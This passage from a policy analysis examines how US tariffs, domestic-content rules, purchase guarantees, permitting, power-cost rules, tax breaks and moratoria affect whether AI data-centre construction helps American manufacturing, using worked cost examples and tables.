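| Other industries keep growing | Faster permits, power-cost rules, training, immigration | Some states make data centres pay for reserved power; tighter immigration |
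| Capacity lasts | Long purchase commitments, steadier building | Mostly private contracts |
| Public money changes the result | Conditions on tax breaks and grants | Federal write-offs have no job conditions; states' rules vary |

### Tariffs on metals

The Trump administration bases its metals tariffs on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. In 2025 it raised the tariff on steel and aluminium to 50%. A Supreme Court decision against other Trump tariffs left this one in place, according to PBS's *Trump's tariffs are causing harm to American manufacturers instead of benefiting them*.

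In April 2026 the administration began charging metal tariffs on the full value of imported products that contain metal, not just the value of the metal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps* lists the main rates as 50% for basic steel and aluminium, 25% for goods made largely of metal, and a temporary 15% for industrial machinery and for grid and cooling equipment. The temporary rate rises to 25% on 1 January 2028, according to White & Case's *United States modifies steel, aluminum, and copper Section 232 tariffs*. Importers pay 10% on goods made with American metal.

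These rules determine how much protection an American transformer factory gets. In the earlier example, a $5 million transformer contains $1 million of electrical steel. An American factory that imports the steel pays a $0.5 million tariff on it. The table compares that with the tariff on an imported finished transformer, excluding any other duties.

| Rule for the imported transformer | Tariff on it | Net advantage to the American factory |
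|---|---|---|
| 50% of metal content, before April 2026 | $0.5 million | None |
| 15% of full value, until the end of 2027 | $0.75 million | $0.25 million |
| 25% of full value, from 2028 | $1.25 million | $0.75 million |
| 10% of full value, if made with American steel | $0.5 million | None |

The new rules therefore favour the American transformer factory more than the old ones did, unless its foreign rival buys American steel. In June the administration extended the 10% rate to some foreign capital equipment containing at least 85% American steel or aluminium by weight, according to Thompson Hine's *President Trump Modifies Section 232 Tariffs on Aluminum, Copper and Steel Imports* (2026). This helps the American steel mill, which gains a customer, but doesn't protect the transformer factory. The factory can't avoid the extra cost by buying from an American mill either, because the mill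 can raise its price towards that of taxed imports.

The share of capacity in use, which the administration cites as evidence that the tariffs work, also rises when a plant closes. The White House's *Strengthening Actions Taken to Adjust Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* reports that aluminium producers now use about 50% of their capacity, up from 39% in 2017, and steelmakers 77%, up from 72%. But the US Geological Survey puts American output of new aluminium at about 740,000 tonnes in 2017 and 670,000 in 2024, so the remaining smelters were busier even though the industry's total output had fallen.

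Metal tariffs have usually hurt metal buyers more than they have helped metal makers. The 2018 tariffs briefly raised employment in metal making but did more harm to industries that use metal, according to Brookings' *Not your grandfather's factory*. The Federal Reserve economists Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce compared industries that were heavily and lightly exposed to the tariffs. They found that protection raised factory employment by about 0.3%, but higher input costs reduced it by 1.1% and foreign retaliation by a further 0.7%.

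The effects of the 2025 tariffs are less clear. The Chicago Fed's *The Short-Run Employment Effects of the 2025 U.S. Tariffs* (2026) measures how much tariffs added to each industry's input costs and how much they protected its own products. In manufacturing, one extra percentage point of cost was associated with about 985 fewer jobs a month, and one extra point of protection with about 1,066 more. The two nearly cancel out, because the industries that got the most protection also had the largest increases in input costs. Neither estimate is statistically different from zero. With only 18 manufacturing industries to compare and data that end in December 2025, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect or a delayed one.

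Tariffs seem to hurt smaller companies most. The Joint Economic Committee of Congress cites a Richmond Fed survey in which nearly 40% of small and mid-sized firms had cancelled or delayed capital spending after the tariffs. These companies would have to add machines for data-centre orders to spread beyond the big equipment makers.

### Tariffs on machinery and computers

On 28 October 2026 President Trump declared that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. He imposed no tariffs, and his officials have 180 days to negotiate with other countries. After that, he could choose tariffs, quotas or a programme to encourage American production (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*).

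A machinery tariff would protect American toolmakers but make every new factory more expensive. *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (Sun, 2026) reports that the United States imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion of machine tools it used in 2025. Some of the most precise types have no confirmed American manufacturer producing them in volume. Under a 15% tariff, a company that needs $40 million of these machines would pay an extra $6 million and still have to import them. A tariff makes more sense for everyday machines, which American plants already build and could build more of.

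The most important tariff decision for AI companies is the one on computers. The 25% tariff on advanced chips exempts chips for American data centres, so $143.2 billion of processing units entered the country largely untaxed in the first half of 2026 (Hsiao, 2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*). If imports continued at that rate, a 25% tariff on all of them would raise about $72 billion a year, nearly twice the CHIPS Act's $39 billion manufacturing fund.

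The exemption may not last. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that an official review of the exemption was due on 1 July but was still unpublished in late August. By then the administration was considering a wider tariff that would cover servers. The exemption was still under review in late October, according to *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (CCIA, 2026). CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, wants to keep the exemption and extend it to data centres below 100 megawatts.

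CCIA calculates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would raise the cost of building a data centre by 15.6%. That is plausible, since computers make up 64% of the cost in the earlier worked example and a quarter of 64% is 16%. CCIA also estimates that the tariff would put $180 billion of investment a year at risk. Its presentation of this as 0.56% of GDP is less convincing, because most of that money would have bought imports. If 27% of the spending stays in the country, losing $180 billion of it would directly reduce GDP by about $50 billion.

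A server tariff would raise costs, which its defenders could accept if it moved production to the United States. It would help American assembly plants such as Wistron's and Foxconn's most if it covered finished servers but not the chips that go into them. A tariff on both would also tax those plants' main input. Neither version would move chip making quickly, because a new fab takes years to build. Developers would pay the tariff in the meantime.

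### Domestic-content rules and purchase commitments

A domestic-content rule makes a benefit depend on where a product comes from. Under the Buy American Act, federal agencies normally favour goods whose American components make up at least 65% of total component cost, rising to 75% in 2029. No such rule covers equipment that a private company buys for its own data centre. Congress could attach one to a tax break or loan, and an agency that leases federal land to a developer could put one in the lease. Josh Zoffer's plan to rebuild supply chains with data-centre demand would need some rule of this kind.

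In The Washington Times (2025), the heads of the National Electrical Manufacturers Association and the Data Center Coalition, which represent equipment makers and their customers, proposed a bonus for manufacturers that meet domestic content rules and compensation for tariffs paid by companies investing in American power infrastructure. They pointed out that some parts had no American supplier yet. In those cases a bonus is gentler than a ban, because a developer that can't find an American transformer can forgo the bonus and still open on time.

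Domestic-content rules can create factory jobs, but the jobs are expensive. The economist Matilde Bombardini and colleagues estimated that federal Buy American rules had created up to 100,000 jobs at a cost of roughly $110,000 to $140,000 each. They expected the recent tightening of the rules on components to cost considerably more per job. World Trade Organization rules forbid subsidies that depend on using domestic goods, but the organisation has had no working appeals body since 2019 and struggles to enforce its rules.

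How a rule defines domestic content matters as much as the percentage it requires. If final assembly in Texas is enough for a server to count as American, developers can comply while nearly all its value still comes from Asia. A rule based on value added would avoid this, but few servers could meet a high threshold today. Electrical and cooling equipment could, because American factories already make much of it.

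Purchase commitments work on a different problem, the fear that orders will disappear after a company has built a plant. The government promises to buy some of the output, or to make up the difference if the market price falls below an agreed floor:

payment = (floor price − market price) × quantity

In July 2025 the Department of Defense made such a promise to MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass rare-earth mine in California. The department guaranteed $110 a kilogram for the company's main magnet metals for ten years. If the market price were $60, the department would owe $50 a kilogram, or $50 million for every thousand tonnes. It would owe nothing if the price stayed above $110. The department also promised that buyers would take all the output of a new magnet factory for ten years.

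Anthropic has proposed a similar guarantee for transformers and circuit breakers. The Defense Production Act, which Trump invoked for grid equipment in April 2026, allows the government to make purchase commitments. If the government guaranteed a price of $4 million for standard transformers, and a slump left a factory with 40 unsold ones worth $2.5 million each, the guarantee would cost $60 million that year. It would cost nothing in a year without a slump.

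Officials may set the price floor too high, and a manufacturer with a guaranteed price has less reason to cut its costs. Most large transformers also suit only one site, so stockpiled units might not fit where they are needed. The government could address this by committing to buy only a few standard designs, which would also help manufacturers learn because workers would build the same model repeatedly. Gas turbine manufacturers don't need a price guarantee while customers are paying deposits for delivery in 2031.

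### OpenAI's request to manufacturers

OpenAI tried a private version of this approach in January 2026. Its *Strengthening the US AI supply chain through domestic manufacturing* (2026) invited American manufacturers to propose factories for data-centre equipment, consumer devices and robots, and called the effort part of "a broader story of reindustrialization". The company argued that clear demand signals could help suppliers expand.

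OpenAI's *Request for Proposals (RFP) U.S. Hardware Manufacturing* (2026) describes the company's aim of making "significant portions" of its hardware in the United States over ten years. Its list for data centres includes generators, transformers, backup power supplies, chillers and the cold plates that draw heat from chips. Applicants had until June to submit up to 25 pages on their site, power supply, finances and technology, including a comparison of their costs with those of foreign plants. OpenAI's criteria for judging proposals include cost and the use of automation, but not employment.

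By early December OpenAI had not announced any suppliers. It plans to choose them in March 2027 and begin joint planning in April. Its request for US suppliers doesn't indicate how much it intends to spend, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Seeks US Suppliers for Planned Robotics, AI Device Push* (2026). A manufacturer can't show a bank the request as proof of future sales, so it has much less reason to risk building a new plant than it would with a purchase commitment.

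OpenAI is also working with Foxconn on data-centre racks that factories across the United States could make, according to I-Connect007's *OpenAI and Foxconn Collaborate to Strengthen U.S. Manufacturing*. That project could eventually affect spending on computers, the largest part of the budget. But the initial agreement with Foxconn did not oblige OpenAI to buy anything either.

The request could still matter if it leads to firm orders. In the worked example, electrical and cooling equipment makes up 18% of a data centre's cost and is half American. Buying all of it domestically would raise the project's domestic share from 27% to 36%.

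### Permits and power costs

AI projects crowd out other industries less when the supply of electricity and workers can grow with demand. Permits often slow that growth. Anthropic reports that connecting a new power plant to the grid usually takes four to six years and that new transmission lines have taken more than ten years on average since 2005. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes up to two years to build. Construction permits in China typically take three to six months.

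Anthropic wants a single federal environmental review to cover many similar data centres, and it proposes building some on military and Department of Energy land, where state and local zoning would not apply. The administration has moved in this direction. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and their power supplies, and the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI projects.

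Faster permits for power lines and generating plants help other manufacturers by easing the competition for electricians and power, but faster permits for data centres add to that competition. Factories need quicker permits too, as TSMC found in Arizona. Reform may do less than its supporters hope until turbine makers catch up with their orders, because new gas plants can't run without turbines. Opponents object that federal sites let developers avoid the communities that have to live beside the projects.

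Power-cost rules try to stop data centres from passing their expenses to other customers. A utility may build lines and substations for a data centre that never opens or uses much less electricity than it reserved, in which case households and factories pay for the unused capacity. A minimum charge prevents this:

capacity charged for = the larger of actual use and a fixed share of reserved capacity

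In July 2025 Ohio regulators required new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. A data centre that reserves 500 megawatts and uses 200 must therefore pay for 425. Developers' requests for power from AEP Ohio then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the abandoned requests were probably speculative, since developers often apply in several places for one project. Virginia regulators have approved a similar minimum charge for the largest customers of the utility Dominion, starting in January 2027.

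Several AI companies now support rules of this kind. In November 2026 OpenAI renewed a promise to pay for all the electricity and grid upgrades its data centres need, and offered financial guarantees in case it cancels a project. It wants lawmakers to require all data-centre developers to cover their electricity costs (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). Google and Anthropic have made similar promises. OpenAI made its announcement two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress on a platform that included limits on data centres, so it may have been trying to prevent stricter rules.

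Data centres can raise manufacturers' electricity costs even if they pay for the grid upgrades they need. In regions such as PJM, a large new user can push up the auction price of generating capacity for everyone. Preventing that requires new power plants, or data centres that use less electricity when demand peaks. OpenAI has promised to reduce its use at such times and wants the government to reward companies that do.

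Flexible data centres, which use less grid power when demand peaks, could make a large difference. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that existing American power systems could serve 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.25% at those times. If a $10 billion data centre has $7 billion of computers that last five years, leaving them idle for 0.25% of the time wastes about $3.5 million of their value a year. The Duke estimate leaves out local bottlenecks in the grid, and some data centres might switch to diesel generators instead of reducing their work.

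Lawmakers also have to decide whom the rules cover. A minimum charge for every user above 25 megawatts could burden an aluminium smelter as well as a data centre. Ohio avoided this by applying its rule only to data centres.

### Training and immigration

Companies train too few people when they expect rivals to hire away the workers they train, which is one reason for the government to pay for training. Since July 2026, federal Pell grants, which help students from low-income families, have covered job-training courses as short as eight weeks. In randomised trials reviewed by the economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues, training programmes aimed at particular industries raised participants' earnings by more than a tenth. Those programmes screened applicants carefully and worked closely with employers, so an ordinary short course may do less, and it can't replace a four-year electrical apprenticeship.

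Public money would do most for reindustrialisation if it paid for skills that factories also need. An electrician can move from a data centre to a car plant when the AI boom slows. Training in transformer winding or chip-plant maintenance adds directly to the manufacturing workforce, but fewer local employers may want those skills.

Immigration can supply experienced workers sooner. Federal Reserve Board research, summarised in Central Banking's *Tariffs not increasing activity or jobs in US manufacturing*, found that changes in immigration policy have reduced the supply of labour and kept American manufacturing below full capacity. It also found no evidence that protected industries with spare capacity had raised production in response to tariffs. Factories that get more orders because of tariffs still need workers to fill them.

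Immigration policy can interfere with factory building. In September 2025 officers raided a battery plant that Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building in Georgia and detained about 475 people, including more than 300 South Koreans. Hyundai's chief executive said the raid would delay the plant by at least two to three months. Later that month Trump set a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, the main type for skilled professionals. The raid and the fee made it harder for foreign manufacturers to bring in people who knew how to start a plant.

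Critics of skilled immigration argue that companies will train fewer Americans if they can recruit abroad. TSMC's continued reliance on Taiwanese staff is some evidence for this. The government could offer temporary visas while a plant starts up and require the company to train a set number of local replacements. But if officials ended the visas before yields were stable, the plant might fail and the local workers would lose their jobs too.

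### Federal write-offs

Companies normally deduct the cost of a building or machine from their taxable profit over many years. The tax law that Trump signed in July 2025 lets them immediately deduct the full cost of most equipment, and of factory buildings whose construction starts before 2029 and which open before 2031. A data centre's servers qualify, but the building doesn't, because its owner does not manufacture physical goods there.

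The company deducts the same total either way, so what it gains is time. The value of the earlier deduction is:

saving per dollar = tax rate × (1 − present value of the normal deductions)

The table uses the 21% federal tax rate and an interest rate of 7%.

| Asset | Normal write-off period | Saving from immediate write-off |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 5 years | 2.3% of cost |
| Most factory machines | 7 years | 3.2% of cost |
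| Factory buildings | 39 years | 13% of cost |
| Data-centre buildings | 39 years | None |

The law therefore favours factories over data centres per dollar invested. Much of the tax relief still goes to AI companies because they buy so many servers. A company that buys $7 billion of computers saves about $160 million and gets most of its tax relief in the first year, when it needs cash for the next data centre.

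The economists Eric Zwick and James Mahon found that earlier laws of this kind, which allowed partial write-offs, raised investment in eligible equipment by about 10% between 2001 and 2004 and 17% between 2008 and 2010. Small companies responded much more strongly than large ones. Lincicome lists the 2025 law among the most likely reasons for the recent growth in factory output. But factory construction has kept falling since the law passed. Companies may need more time to plan new plants, or tariffs and high interest rates may have outweighed the tax saving.

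Congress attached no job or domestic-content conditions to the write-offs. This keeps them simple and prevents officials from favouring particular companies. But the government also pays for investments companies would have made anyway. And if cheaper servers lead hyperscalers to borrow even more, the tax break may raise interest rates for the factories it is supposed to help.

### State tax exemptions

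More than 30 states let data-centre owners buy servers and other equipment without paying sales tax. At a 6% tax rate, the exemption saves an owner $420 million on $7 billion of computers, and the owner saves again each time they are replaced. Bahar and Wright report that Virginia's exemption cost the state an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the projected cost in Texas is approaching $3.3 billion, citing research by the watchdog group Good Jobs First.

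Whether the exemptions are worth their cost depends mostly on how many data centres would have come without them. Bahar and Wright find that in counties with hyperscale campuses, state incentives equal about 2% of construction investment. They argue that power, land and fibre determine where hyperscalers build. In counties with colocation centres, which rent space to other companies, incentives equal 62% of investment and may well change decisions. States may therefore be paying hyperscalers for projects they would have built anyway and attracting colocation centres, which bring the smallest employment benefits.

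A small incentive can still determine the choice between two otherwise equal sites. In 2019 Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that 90% of the investment by companies receiving the exemption would not have come to the state without it. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed studies of business incentives in general and concluded that a typical incentive changes between 2% and 25% of location decisions. If the auditors were right, about $160 million of Virginia's $1.6 billion went to projects that would have come to Virginia anyway. At Bartik's highest estimate of 25%, that amount would be $1.2 billion.

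Even the auditors' estimate is discouraging for the country as a whole, because a data centre that a tax break draws to Virginia would usually have been built in another state. The exemptions also apply equally to American and imported equipment. States could keep them for American-made switchgear and chillers and tax the rest, but none would want to do so while its neighbours exempted everything. Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have been reconsidering their programmes.

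### Job conditions and clawbacks

A state can make a company earn its tax break. Virginia generally requires a data-centre owner to invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs. Some agreements pay only after the jobs exist, as Wisconsin's did with Foxconn. Others pay in advance and include a clawback, which requires the company to return money if it misses its targets:

repayment = public support × (1 − jobs created / jobs promised)

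Under a proportional repayment rule, a company that receives $100 million for 1,000 promised jobs but creates 400 must repay $60 million. Paying after the jobs are created is safer, because a failed company may have nothing left to return and officials may hesitate to demand money from a struggling local employer. But a small manufacturer may need the money upfront to build.

Job targets make sense for a server plant, but a government that subsidises a chip fab for security should care more about wafer output. Intel had milestones of this sort until the government took its shares and released it from them. Almost any large data centre will meet a target of 50 jobs, so requiring the owner to buy American equipment or pay for new generating capacity would do more for reindustrialisation.

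Even a well-written target counts gross jobs, so a company can meet it by hiring people from a factory across the road.

### The case for slowing construction

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. It would stop construction of large new AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety, worker protection and the environment. The bill had not become law by early December, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January.

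Local governments have gone further. More than 100 communities have enacted moratoria, according to Bahar and Wright. On 3 November, voters in ten states considered 41 measures on data centres and supported restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures, and four of its cities, including Conneaut and Defiance, banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts. Several places approved outright bans. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had called for a pause until state legislators could pass restrictions.

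Most supporters of a pause want to protect their electricity bills, water or neighbourhoods, but a pause could also help American industry. A developer that builds in 2027 has to buy much of its equipment from abroad because American plants are full or not yet open. If some of that construction waited until 2029, Hitachi Energy's transformer plant in Virginia and TSMC's second Arizona fab could supply part of it. Slower building would also leave more electricians and credit for other industries.

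The main reply is that suppliers expand only because they expect orders. Under a moratorium with no end date, a switchgear maker would not know when its customers would return, and it might cancel the new plant that the moratorium was supposed to allow time to build. Such a pause would also hurt American suppliers more than its effect on total spending suggests, because construction, electrical equipment and cooling provide most of the domestic value. Supporters of the building programme add that China would not pause.

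Local bans reduce the national total less, but their effect on location lasts longer. A developer that Ohio towns turn away can build in another state or abroad, perhaps where environmental rules are looser. If enough towns refuse, though, the result is an unplanned national slowdown. A published annual limit on new grid connections would achieve the industrial aim better than either kind of moratorium, because manufacturers could see how much equipment their customers would need in each of the next ten years and build plants to match.

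### Where the goals conflict

Several of these policies help one part of American industry by making another part pay.

| Policy | Likely winners | Likely losers |
|---|---|---|
| Steel and aluminium tariffs | Metal producers | Makers of transformers, chillers and generators |
| Lower tariff for foreign equipment made with American metal | Metal producers | American equipment makers |
| Machinery tariffs | Makers of machine tools and robots | Companies building or modernising factories |
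| Server tariffs | American server assemblers | Data-centre owners, and their other suppliers if they build less |
| Faster permits for data centres | Builders and equipment suppliers | Others competing for power and workers |
| Moratoria | Neighbours and other electricity users | Suppliers that have expanded to meet demand |

Tariffs can also cancel out tax breaks. The immediate write-off saves a manufacturer about 3% of the cost of a machine, while a 15% tariff on the same machine would cost it five times what the write-off saves. PBS reports that the Association of Equipment Manufacturers has asked for tax credits to offset its members' tariff costs and for relief on parts that American suppliers can't provide in quantity. Granting the relief would be simpler than collecting the tariff and refunding it through the tax system.

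### A hands-off package and a conditional one

Under a hands-off package, the government would speed up all permits, keep the write-offs and remove tariffs on metals, machinery and computers. Companies would buy wherever they liked. Factories would pay less for steel and tools, data centres would open sooner, and lobbyists would have fewer favours to seek. American suppliers would have to win orders without help, which is realistic for gas turbines and some cooling equipment but unlikely for large transformers and most computers.

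A conditional package would also speed up permits and exempt parts that no American company makes. Developers that received tax breaks or federal land would have to buy American electrical and cooling equipment where available and pay for the power capacity they reserved. Makers of standard transformers would get a temporary purchase guarantee. Support for factories would depend on their output, and every programme would have an end date.

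The conditions need not be expensive. In the $10 billion example, $0.9 billion of electrical and cooling equipment comes from abroad. If American versions cost 20% more, switching to them would add $180 million, or 1.8%, to the cost of the data centre. A 25% tariff on its servers and storage would add as much as $1.6 billion, or 16%.

American factories could still gain work even if the conditions discouraged some construction. They supply about $1.6 billion of the equipment value in the hands-off case and would supply about $2.5 billion under the conditional package, so developers would have to build 36% fewer data centres to erase that gain. Builders, however, gain nothing from the conditions and would lose work with every cancelled project.

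That calculation assumes American plants can fill the orders. Today a strict content requirement would mostly lengthen their queues and raise their prices, since many transformer and turbine makers already have full order books. The requirement would have to start low and rise on a published schedule as new plants opened, including Siemens Energy's transformer lines in 2027 and Hitachi Energy's factory in 2028. Congress would then have to resist requests from developers for waivers and from manufacturers to keep the protection after 2030.
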